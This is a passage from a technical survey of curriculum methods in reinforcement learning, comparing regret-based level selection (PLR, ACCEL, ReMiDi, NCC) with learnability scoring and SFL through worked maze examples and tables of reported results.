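where R_max is the highest return the solver has ever obtained there. The formula suits tasks that pay out only at the end. If rewards arrive along the way, later predictions cover only the rewards still to come, and comparing them with the return for a whole attempt would inflate the score. For such tasks Jiang and colleagues use R_max − V(s₀), which involves only the prediction at the start.

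### Maximum Monte Carlo on the four mazes

The table shows MaxMC scores for the four example mazes, first with accurate predictions and then with faulty ones. For simplicity, the prediction V stays the same throughout an attempt, so the score is R_max − V.

| Task | True regret | Best recorded return | Accurate prediction | Score | Faulty prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
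| B: always solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C: solved half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D: solvable, never yet solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With accurate predictions, MaxMC gives the true regret for A, B and C. D scores zero because its best recorded return is zero. The solver's record contains no evidence that the maze can be completed, so D looks the same as A. PAIRED had the same problem, but its antagonist might find the route first. With one solver, D keeps scoring zero until that solver completes it.

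If the solver completes D once, the best recorded return jumps to 1 while the prediction is still close to 0, so the score is nearly 1 and D goes to the top of the buffer. A can never rise this way. But by then D has probably left the buffer, or never entered it, because its score was low. In practice, PLR relies on the solver learning useful skills on mazes like C and then completing a new maze that resembles D.

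With the faulty predictions, B scores 0.6 and outranks C, although the solver has nothing left to learn on B. Such errors are easy to make because the network's only input is what the solver observes. If the solver's first view of B looks like the start of many mazes the solver fails, the network will predict too low a return. Positive value loss has the same weakness, since every success on B then exceeds the predicted return and raises the score. Rutherford and colleagues later found that in practice both scores track the success rate rather than regret.

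Replaying B also trains the value network on B, which should correct the prediction if the network can distinguish B from the harder mazes. MaxMC has an advantage here because R_max does not fall when the solver gets worse. If the solver forgets how to complete B and the network's prediction drops accordingly, B's score rises and the algorithm replays it.

### Training on fewer levels: robust replay

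In the original loop, the solver trains both on replayed levels and on new random ones. Jiang and colleagues (2021) model this as a game with two teachers. One supplies a share q of the levels and always picks those with the highest regret, while the other supplies the rest at random. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the solver's worst-case regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

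2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q),

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. For returns between 0 and 1 and a replay share of one half, this comes to 1. That guarantees nothing, since regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. With a replay share of 0.9, the bound is 0.2.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how random levels do harm. Suppose there are two special levels and many ordinary ones, and half of all training levels are replays while the rest are random. A specialist policy earns 1 on one special level and nothing anywhere else. A compromise policy earns slightly over 0.5 on one special level, nothing on the other, and slightly over 0.25 on every ordinary level. If the regret-seeking teacher alternates between the two special levels, a specialist averages about 0.25 over training, and a compromise policy averages slightly more. The solver therefore settles on an even mixture of the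 two compromise policies, which has a regret of about 0.75 on each special level. An even mixture of the two specialists would have a regret of 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy changes step 3 of the loop. The solver still attempts every new level, but the algorithm uses the attempt only to score the level, not to update the policy. All training then comes from replayed levels, so q is effectively 1 and the bound shrinks to zero. The minimax-regret argument behind PAIRED applies again, with the buffer supplying the high-regret levels. This version, called *robust PLR*, does not train on half of the solver's attempts when the replay share is one half.

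The argument assumes that the score equals the true regret, that the buffer contains the highest-regret levels possible, and that training reaches an equilibrium. The four mazes show how the first assumption fails. The second depends on random generation happening to produce those levels, and the staleness term also replays levels regardless of their regret. On the third, Jiang and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee convergence. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an algorithm that provably converges in the zero-sum setting and outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

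REPAIRED, the repair for PAIRED from the previous section, applies the same rule to levels from a trained generator and keeps a separate buffer for each of the two solvers. Because the generator and the buffers both favor high-regret levels, no random teacher trains the solvers toward a different objective, and the theorem gives an exact minimax-regret policy at equilibrium.

Discarding data improved results in the 25-block mazes. After 250 million steps, the average return over the eight test mazes was 0.4 for random levels, 0.5 for PLR and 0.6 for robust PLR. Robust PLR reached 0.7 after 500 million steps, when it had made as many policy updates as ordinary PLR had after 250 million. The differences were larger on the hand-designed maze called Maze, where random training scored 0.0, PLR 0.3 and robust PLR 0.6. With 50 blocks per maze, solvers from random training and from every replay method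 completed almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps, so selection made little difference in the end.

On the Formula One tracks, robust PLR beat ordinary PLR by a statistically significant margin while training on half as much data. It also outperformed AttentionAgent, then the best published solver for that simulator, with less than 0.25% as many environment steps. Robust PLR did this without training a level generator; only PAIRED and REPAIRED trained one in that comparison. Jiang and colleagues suggest that only a few features of a level may affect its regret, which would make good levels easy to find by chance. They expect random search to do worse in larger and more complicated spaces.

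### Editing levels: ACCEL

PLR can identify good levels but doesn't use them to create new ones, which it still generates at random. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) addresses this with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds an editing step to robust PLR. After the solver has trained on a stored level, the algorithm makes a few random changes to a copy, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. The solver attempts the edited level without a policy update, and the level enters the buffer if its positive value loss is high enough.

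ACCEL assumes that a small change to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level, which lets difficulty build up gradually. In the maze experiments, it began with empty rooms. A few added blocks create a detour that the solver sometimes misses. Once the solver has mastered the detour, further edits lengthen it.

This offers a way around the problem with D. ACCEL still cannot use its score to identify a solvable maze that the solver has never completed. But it can build up to a maze with a long, winding route by way of mazes with shorter routes, each of which the solver completes some of the time. Smoothness fails for some edits, since a single block can seal off the goal and turn a useful maze into A. Such a maze scores about zero and stays out of the buffer, so ACCEL wastes only the attempt needed to score it.

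Like POET, ACCEL evolves levels by mutation, but it filters them by estimated regret instead of hand-chosen score thresholds and trains a single solver for all levels instead of one per level.

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained maze solvers for 20,000 policy updates, or about 350 million steps. Random generation and robust PLR drew mazes with 0 to 60 blocks. On the held-out test mazes, ACCEL's interquartile mean solve rate (the average of the middle half of results) was close to 100%, while robust PLR's was below 80%. This measure ignores the worst quarter of results, which may partly explain why ACCEL's plain average in Mediratta and colleagues' later tests was only 61%. On much larger 51 × 51 mazes, ACCEL's solvers succeeded in 53% of trials and robust PLR's in 25%, while all the other methods failed. The successful solvers had learned, roughly, to follow the left-hand wall, which works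 in any maze whose walls are all connected.

The gap was wider in POET's two-legged walking simulator. With eight terrain parameters to vary, ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible performance across five test terrains, almost three times robust PLR's score. Most random terrain in this simulator is probably too hard to learn from. A walker trained only on such terrain may just learn to avoid falling, as the walkers trained directly on POET's hardest courses did.

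The next table gives solve rates from a second experiment, with the five terrain parameters that POET used. ALP-GMM, another curriculum method, favours regions of the parameter space where the solver's returns are changing fastest.

| Test terrain | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
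| Mixed obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extremely challenging mixtures | 1% | 2% | 12% |

The terrain in the last row exceeds all three of POET's thresholds for stump height, gap width and ground roughness. The share of such levels in ACCEL's buffer grew during training, although the algorithm does not explicitly reward extreme parameters. In the larger eight-parameter experiment, ACCEL used less than 0.5% as many environment steps as POET.

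POET's walkers may still be better at the particular courses they evolved with. Parker-Holder and colleagues recreated six of POET's extremely challenging courses. ACCEL's solvers seldom completed them, though nine of ten training runs produced a solver that completed at least one course in 100 trials. This test was harder than POET's because ACCEL's solvers faced a new random version of the course every time, while each POET walker faced one fixed course.

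To see which part of ACCEL mattered, Parker-Holder and colleagues added editing to PLR without the simple starting levels. Editing improved results in both the mazes and the walking simulator, while starting with simple levels mattered more in the walking simulator than in the mazes. Starting simple may not help in every environment. An empty room is an obvious starting point for a maze, but in a game such as hide-and-seek, a level that is easy for the solver may need a complicated design.

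### Later use as baselines

Researchers still compare new methods with PLR and ACCEL, as *TRACED* (2025) and *PACE* do. Regret-based selection has also helped against *goal misgeneralization*, in which a solver learns to pursue something that coincides with the intended goal in most training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) mixed a small share of levels where the two goals differ into the training distribution. A solver that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on those levels, so regret-based methods usually selected them more often than random sampling did. In one environment, solvers trained with any of these methods learned the intended goal when the goals differed in only 1% of the underlying levels, while solvers trained with random sampling did not.

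The ranking of the methods has been less stable. In the maze experiments of *PACE*, the strongest baseline was PLR with its original score, at an interquartile mean of 80.8%, ahead of both robust PLR and ACCEL. This reverses the order that the 2021 and 2022 papers reported. *PACE* reached 96.4% with a similar setup of random levels, a buffer and rank-based replay, but a different score for ranking levels. In Craftax, a survival game with crafting and combat, robust PLR was the best baseline at 0.618, compared with 0.694 for *PACE*, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

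In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to the standard mazes and found that PLR performed extremely poorly with either positive value loss or MaxMC. The solver can ignore the key and door in most random mazes, and only a few require it to fetch the key first. Mead and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the scores. They argue that the solver usually does worse than it predicted on a hard level, which positive value loss ignores, and that MaxMC registers nothing until the solver has made at least one good attempt.

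Their replacement score takes the highest return that the value network predicted during a stretch of an attempt as an estimate of what was possible, and subtracts the return that the solver went on to achieve. With this score, PLR became the best of the existing methods on the key mazes. But an impossible level would score high if the network overestimated its return, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the solver has never completed. D therefore still scores the same as A.

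A better score also cannot help if the random generator rarely produces the right levels. When Mead and colleagues enlarged the training mazes from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 squares, PLR and ACCEL fell well behind a trained generator that builds each maze while the solver explores it, even though all three used the new score. The trained generator took about four times as long to run.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, report a similar limit in Craftax. Their system, DiCode, has a language model write the code for new levels, and its solvers achieved a mean return of 48.55 after 2 billion steps. The strongest baseline, a solver trained with no curriculum, reached 41.59, so PLR did not improve on ordinary training. They did not test ACCEL. PLR could choose only among random seeds, which change the terrain but not the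 rules of the game or the order in which a player must acquire skills. DiCode's levels can start the solver with better equipment or weaken its enemies, and its solvers defeated one late-game enemy in 15% of episodes, while no baseline ever defeated it. DiCode keeps PLR's replay formula for choosing among stored levels but ranks them by learnability instead of estimated regret.

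## When the highest-regret tasks cannot be improved

Maximising regret can cause problems even when regret is calculated exactly. Sometimes the solver cannot tell which of several levels it is in, and no single policy is best on all of them. Some of its regret is then *irreducible*, meaning that training cannot remove it. A generator that maximises regret keeps returning to such levels, and the solver stops improving on the others. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this *regret stagnation* in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

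### Two levels that look the same

Their example uses T-mazes, in which the solver stands at a fork with an invisible goal to its left or right. The solver receives a reward of 1 for turning towards the goal and −1 for turning away. The generator can also build ordinary mazes, which look different and give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

Let q be the probability that the solver turns left. If the goal is on the left, the solver's expected return is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The best possible return is 1, so the regret is 2(1 − q). If the goal is on the right, the regret is 2q. The two regrets add to 2, so the larger one is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when q = 0.5. In an ordinary maze with pass rate p, the regret is 0.9(1 − p).

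| Policy | Regret, goal left | Regret, goal right | Regret, ordinary maze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left, fails ordinary mazes | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Turns at random, fails ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Turns at random, solves half of ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Turns at random, solves all ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last three policies tie under minimax regret, although one of them solves every ordinary maze and another solves none.

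Once the solver turns at random, the generator earns 1 for either T-maze and at most 0.9 for an ordinary maze, so it builds only T-mazes. It has to build both equally often, because if it favoured goals on the left, the solver would learn to turn left, and the generator could then earn up to 2 by switching to goals on the right. Random turns and an even mixture of T-mazes therefore form a Nash equilibrium. The solver still succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, but the updates from the two T-mazes cancel on average, so it learns nothing from them. It also never practises on ordinary mazes.

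PAIRED's success theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that some single policy succeeds on every solvable level. Each T-maze is solvable, but no policy reliably solves both.

Hidden information does not always cause irreducible regret. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that the loss disappears whenever some action is best in every situation the solver might be in. If two mazes look alike at the start and both require a step forward, the solver loses nothing by not knowing which one it is in. When the best actions conflict, a better internal representation cannot remove the loss, because the missing information never reaches the solver.

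Minimax regret also ignores how common each level is. If 90% of T-mazes outside training had the goal on the left, always turning left would earn 0.8 on average and turning at random would earn 0. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that minimax regret limits the largest shortfall on any level and does not aim for high average performance. Beukman and colleagues mention an earlier method, SAMPLR, that corrects the solver's guesses by training on simulated steps drawn from the true distribution of the hidden parameters. SAMPLR assumes that the generator and the true distribution cover the same range of levels. That assumption fails if the generator has stopped building ordinary mazes.

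### Refining the objective

Beukman and colleagues' alternative, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, breaks the ties in the table by solving a series of games. The first is the ordinary minimax-regret game, which in the example ends with random turns and an even mixture of T-mazes. Each later game removes the levels the generator has just used and fixes the solver's behaviour on every trajectory (sequence of observations and actions) that the solver could produce on those levels. The solver can then change its behaviour only on other trajectories, while the generator looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels. The series ends once the generator has used every level.

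In the example, the second game contains only ordinary mazes. Their observations never occur in a T-maze, so the solver is free to learn these mazes and ends up with the policy in the last row of the table.

Beukman and colleagues prove that no round changes the regret on levels from earlier rounds. A round also cannot raise the largest regret on the remaining levels, because the solver can always keep its previous policy. The final policy is therefore still a minimax-regret policy. However, if an ordinary maze starts with the same view as a T-maze, the solver has to start both in the same way, even if a different start would be better in the ordinary maze. The method may therefore miss the lowest worst-case regret an unconstrained policy could reach on the remaining levels.

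A simpler rule would have the solver minimise its worst-case regret again at every point in an attempt. Beukman and colleagues use a bet to show how this can increase regret. The solver receives a signal that correctly identifies which of two levels it is in 99% of the time, then bets $100 on one of them. Following the signal earns 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = $98 on average in either level. The best possible amount is $100, so the regret is $2. But if the solver minimises worst-case regret after seeing the signal, it treats both levels as possible and ignores how unlikely one of them is. It then tosses a coin to choose its bet, which earns nothing on average and has a regret of $100.

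### ReMiDi and its experiments

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is a training algorithm for this objective. Beukman and colleagues built it on robust PLR, with exact regret as the score:

1. Run robust PLR with one buffer for a fixed number of iterations (1,000 in the maze experiments), and assume that training has roughly converged.
2. Start a new buffer.
3. For each new random level, replay the solver's actions on the levels in the earlier buffers and compare the observations. Reject the new level if its whole trajectory matches one of theirs.
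4. Otherwise, admit the level if its regret is high enough, and update the policy only on the parts of trajectories that differ from those on earlier levels.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a set number of buffers is in use (four in the mazes), then continue training with the last one.

The theory requires a separate policy for each round, but this version trains a single network throughout, so later updates can change behaviour that should stay fixed.

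The first test used six one-step levels with two possible actions. When every level had its own observation, ordinary regret-based training reached zero regret on all six. Beukman and colleagues then grouped the levels into three pairs and gave both levels in each pair the same observation but opposite correct actions. The rewards were ±1 for both levels in the first pair. In each of the other two pairs, they were ±0.7 for one level and ±0.1 for the other. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is 1 for the first pair and 0.175 for each of the others. The solver reaches 0.175 by choosing the correct action for the ±0.7 level seven times in eight. Ordinary training soon used only the first pair and did not reach the lowest regret on the other two, while ReMiDi reached it on all three.

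In another test, the solver had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The answer was visible on some levels, with rewards of ±1, and hidden on others, with rewards of ±10. Guessing on a hidden-answer level returns about −9.7 on average, so its regret is about 19.7, whereas regret on a visible-answer level never exceeds 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden-answer levels, and its solver failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's solver was right every time on visible-answer levels. When the answer was hidden, both solvers were right about once in 64 attempts, which is the best possible rate.

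The maze experiments followed the same pattern. When T-mazes made up about half of the random levels, robust PLR ended up training almost exclusively on them and did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes. In a variant, about half of the levels blanked out everything the solver saw. Robust PLR again concentrated on these levels and did worse than ReMiDi, but its solver still completed many of the test mazes, so training on levels with irreducible regret can evidently teach something useful.

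The last test used simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk while the generator distorted its actions, and on others it had to guess an arbitrary action for a reward of ±10,000. The table gives mean returns for walking without distortion.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR, exact regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Robust PLR, lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
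| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to have high irreducible regret, and they say that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. For example, Rutherford and colleagues report that in JaxNav, a robot-navigation simulator, selecting levels by the solver's failure rate worked very well when all the levels were solvable and the failure rate therefore closely matched regret.

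Beukman and colleagues also suggest that imperfect regret estimates make stagnation less likely, but this cannot be true of every estimate. Once a solver has guessed correctly in a T-maze, its best recorded return is 1, while an accurate prediction of its average return is 0. MaxMC scores the maze by the difference, 1, which is exactly the maze's irreducible regret.

ReMiDi has to check whether an earlier level could have produced a given trajectory. Replaying the actions is enough in a deterministic simulator, but an environment with random events would require either a record of the random seed or a learned model of which trajectories are likely.

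### What the guarantee still protects against

The minimax-regret guarantee is strongest when the solver can see everything that matters, because one policy can then be optimal on every level. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use this to study solvers that learn the wrong goal.

In one of the paper's environments, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training levels and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best average return could therefore stop at this policy. The policy could fail almost completely in a setting where the cheese is usually elsewhere. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible.

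A policy within ε of minimax regret cannot fail this way if the new levels come from the set available to the generator. Since one policy can be optimal on every level, the minimax regret (the smallest possible worst-case regret) is zero. A policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best return on every mixture is within ε of minimax regret.

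Irreducible regret weakens this result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the permitted loss grows from ε to ε plus a gap, which is the minimax regret over all levels minus the lowest regret any policy could have on the new mixture. In the T-maze example, the minimax regret is 1 and the lowest possible regret on ordinary mazes is 0, so the gap is 1. Regret on ordinary mazes cannot exceed 0.9, so the guarantee does not constrain it. They suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues as a remedy.

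In the experiments, solvers trained on randomly sampled levels learned the wrong goal until levels that distinguished it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in two environments and 1% in a third. When ACCEL had the exact best return for each level, its solvers generally learned the intended goal at every nonzero share of these levels tested, down to 0.001%.

With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in one environment, where a mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the rare levels where chests were scarce, this strategy wasted time. The solver seldom got a high return on those levels by chance, so their estimated regret was too low. The method also depends on the reward being correct on the rare levels, and on the generator being able to find or build them.

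### Whether training converges

These guarantees apply to policies that are at or near minimax regret, and training may never produce such a policy. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) identifies two sources of instability. Each policy update changes what the solver encounters within a level, as in any reinforcement learning, and an adaptive generator also changes the mixture of levels.

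Some recent theory still describes only the equilibrium. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write training environments together with hints, and estimates regret as the difference between the solver's returns with and without the hint. It proves that the solver has zero regret on every valid environment at every pure Nash equilibrium, where the solver settles on a single policy. The proof assumes that one policy can do as well without hints as with them on all environments at once. T-mazes violate this assumption because a hint such as "turn left" gives the solver information it cannot get any other way. The theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

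Monette and colleagues do prove convergence, in what they describe as the first such result for environment design. They argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium because both its solver and its generator are neural networks, which makes the joint optimisation problem poorly behaved. Their method, NCC, replaces the generator network with a list of probabilities y, one for each level in a fixed, finite set. For a solver with parameters x, the objective is

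min over x, max over y of [ Σᵢ yᵢ · Regret(x, i) + α · H(y) ].

H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, and α is the weight on it. For any given solver, the entropy term gives the generator a single best choice of probabilities. The proof also requires every level to keep a minimum probability and the generator to learn much faster than the solver.

Under these conditions, at least one policy visited during training is nearly *stationary*, meaning that small changes to its parameters would barely improve its result against the generator's best response. That policy could still be far from the minimax-regret policy, and it may not be the last one in the run. The version that Monette and colleagues tested also departs from the theory, for instance by replacing levels during training.

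The entropy term slows stagnation but does not prevent it. If we ignore the minimum probability, the generator's best response gives each level a share of training proportional to exp(regret/α). With the two T-mazes, one ordinary maze and α = 0.1, the ordinary maze gets about 16% of training while the solver always fails it. Once the solver succeeds in that maze half the time, the share falls to about 0.2%, although the solver still has much to learn there. Beukman and colleagues likewise expect stronger entropy terms to help without removing the underlying problem.

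In standard mazes, where regret can be computed exactly, NCC with regret clearly outperformed the other methods on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a more varied grid-world benchmark, NCC considerably improved on earlier methods only when it scored levels by learnability, and the convergence proof does not cover that score.

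## Learnability: scoring tasks by how inconsistently they are solved

The learnability score that helped NCC in XLand-Minigrid needs neither a second solver nor a value network. It depends only on the solver's pass rate p:

learnability = p(1 − p).

The score falls from 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and to zero at 0% or 100%. Three successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

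Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) proposed a slightly more general version, p(p* − p), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where p* is the success rate of the best possible policy on the task. Since p* is usually unknown, they set it to 1, which gives p(1 − p), and used the score to choose from a fixed pool of tasks. Rutherford and colleagues applied the simplified score to environment design, where a random generator supplies as many levels as needed. *Kinetix* (2024) gives the same definition for physics-based control tasks.

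### Three justifications

The simplest argument for the learnability score, p(1 − p), is that it multiplies the chance of success by the room for improvement. The solver gets a rewarded attempt to learn from with probability p, and its pass rate can still rise by 1 − p. If some policy always succeeds on the task, 1 − p is also the solver's regret, so learnability is regret multiplied by the pass rate.

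Tzannetos and colleagues tested each factor alone and found that both are necessary. In one environment, which has a pool of 100 tasks, the solver steers a point through a gate to a goal. In the other, which has a pool of 24,000, it uses basic commands to turn one grid pattern into another. The table gives success rates over each pool after a million training steps.

| Tasks chosen more often when this is high | Point and gate | Grid patterns |
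|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p), with p from extra attempts | 84% | 76% |
| p(1 − p), with p from the value network | 71% | 71% |
| Prioritized level replay's score | 69% | 70% |
| Nothing (uniform choice) | 36% | 64% |
| p alone | 50% | 11% |
| 1 − p alone | 1% | 1% |

The last two rows correspond to the rules from the first section that reward a generator for the solver's success or failure. The first row takes a lot of computation because its extra attempts raised the total to 17 million environment steps in one environment and 34 million in the other.

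The second justification is statistical. A pass-or-fail reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance measures how much the outcomes of different attempts differ, and policy-gradient methods learn from those differences.

The third concerns the size of the learning step. Suppose that a single parameter θ controls the solver's pass rate on a task through the logistic function:

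p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The derivative of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p. A basic policy-gradient update multiplies the derivative for the observed outcome by the reward and a learning rate η. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the expected change in θ is

E[Δθ] = η · [p · 1 · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · 0 · (−p)] = η · p(1 − p).

The expected step is therefore exactly proportional to learnability. The gain in the pass rate is smaller still for very easy and very hard tasks, because the slope of the logistic curve is also p(1 − p). For small steps, the gain is about η[p(1 − p)]², so the pass rate rises almost eight times as fast on a task solved half the time as on one solved 10% of the time.

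Tzannetos and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a solver that chooses between two actions, assuming that practice on one task doesn't change the solver's behaviour on any other. The proof therefore doesn't account for transfer between tasks, which is usually the reason for generating training tasks.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to large networks such as language models. It shows that the improvement from one small update is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that reflects how strongly the network's choices respond to its parameters. This upper bound implies that a task with almost no learnability cannot teach the solver much directly, but it does not guarantee that a task with high learnability will.

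### How GRPO weights a task

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out GRPO's exact update for a group of attempts at the same task. If k of G attempts succeed, the standard deviation of the rewards is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Dividing by σ gives each successful attempt an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failed attempt one of −√(k/(G − k)). Averaged over the group, the update is

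σ · (mean gradient of the successes − mean gradient of the failures),

where an attempt's gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes that attempt more likely. If k is 0 or G, σ is zero and so is the update.

Without the division by σ, the multiplier in front of the brackets becomes σ², which equals (k/G)(1 − k/G), the learnability estimated from the group. Dividing by σ therefore changes the weighting from p(1 − p) to its square root, which is flatter. In a group of eight, the division raises the weight of a question answered correctly once from 44% to 66% of the weight of one answered correctly four times. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded pass rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raised the share of the gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

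Foster and colleagues say the division removes the link between learnability and gradient size. That is true of their upper bound, but a square-root link remains in the exact formula. They also report that several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's training worked much better without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO. Another variant, DAPO, keeps the division and discards the groups that produce no update.

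Groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail are common. For a task with pass rate p, the probability that a group of G attempts turns out this way is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, this is under 1% when the pass rate is 50% but 66% when it is 5%. Bay and Yearick estimate that the probability averages 44% over Big-Math.

The groups that do produce an update are also unrepresentative. At a pass rate of 5%, groups of eight that contain both outcomes average about 15% correct, because the groups with no correct answer have dropped out. The baseline is then too high, so a correct answer gets too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this happens on every question with a pass rate below 50%, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it.

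### Regret and learnability on the four mazes

The next table applies both scores to the four example mazes.

| Task | Best possible return | Pass rate p | Exact regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: always solved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: solved half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D: solvable, never yet solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scores agree on A and B but differ on D. Exact regret ranks D highest because the solver has the most to gain there, but learnability gives D zero because the solver cannot yet learn anything from it by policy gradients. Learnability never selects an unsolvable maze, but it also excludes every solvable maze that the solver has not yet completed.

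This is less of a disadvantage in practice than it appears in the table, because exact regret is rarely available. The estimates from PAIRED and maximum Monte Carlo also stay near zero for D until a solver has completed it.

Learnability also undervalues some tasks the solver occasionally completes. If the solver's pass rate on a task is 5%, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, giving an estimated score of zero. Even with a perfect estimate, a task solved 10% of the time scores the same as one solved 90% of the time, although the first task has nine times as much regret.

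Ignoring D does little harm if practice on easier mazes eventually enables the solver to complete it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) casts doubt on this for language models, finding that learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others. Correct answers to problems with low pass rates become even rarer, and a model that learns only from its own attempts then gets no signal that would reverse the decline. Training on tasks like C might therefore make the solver less likely to complete a task like D.

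### What the regret estimates were selecting

Rutherford and colleagues turned to learnability after finding that existing methods did no better than training on random levels in JaxNav's multi-robot setting. JaxNav's robots steer by distance readings from a laser scanner and move continuously instead of square by square.

To see what the methods were selecting, Rutherford and colleagues took the best solver trained by prioritized level replay (PLR) with maximum Monte Carlo in the single-robot version. They ran it on random levels and kept 2,500, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate, from never solved to always solved. They then ran it on each level again, with ten parallel copies of 512 steps each, and compared the average scores with the success rates.

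Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability, and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that many levels the solver had already mastered scored as high as levels on the frontier. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that the cause is poor value estimates, since the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

The contents of the level buffers, averaged over training, point the same way:

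| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 69% |
| Buffers of PLR (either score) | 0.01–0.02 | 84–85% |
| Buffers of ACCEL (either score) | 0.01 | 94–97% |
| Chosen by p(1 − p) | 0.22 | 59% |

By this measure, PLR and ACCEL selected levels that were hardly more useful than random ones, and easier on average.

These results are evidence against the estimates of regret, not regret itself. When all levels are solvable, failure rate closely matches regret. In that setting, selecting levels by failure rate was the only method that equalled learnability on both of Rutherford and colleagues' tests for single-robot JaxNav. When they included unsolvable levels, the same method did poorly because it favoured levels like A.

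### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), works as follows with its default settings:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current solver on each for 2,000 steps, without updating it, and record the success rate.
3. Store the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
4. Train for 50 iterations on batches of 256 levels, half drawn uniformly from the store and half generated at random.
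5. Discard the store and start again.

SFL does not need PLR's staleness term because it replaces all its scores at regular intervals. The best settings varied between environments. In JaxNav, for example, Rutherford and colleagues stored only 100 levels and did not train on any random ones.

They also objected to the usual practice of testing solvers on a few hand-designed levels, because such levels are arbitrary and do not show how a solver does in its worst cases. They instead draw 10,000 random levels known to be solvable and run the solver ten times on each. They then rerun it on the levels with the lowest success rates, such as the worst 1%. The second run is needed because some levels fall in the worst 1% through bad luck, so reusing the first results would make the solver look worse than it is. Statisticians call the average success rate from the second run the *conditional value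 at risk*.

SFL did best in all four test domains, though by varying margins:

- In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates over the 10,000 levels, but SFL's solvers did better on their worst levels.
- In JaxNav with four robots, where a level's score is the sum of the robots' learnabilities, SFL beat every other method on both hand-designed and random levels.
- In the standard mazes of Minigrid, the methods were about equal on hand-designed levels, and SFL was ahead on the worst cases. With half as many walls, this advantage disappeared.
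- In XLand-Minigrid, where each task has its own rules and goal, SFL beat PLR and random selection in both average return and worst cases. ACCEL does not apply there because the tasks come from a fixed database.

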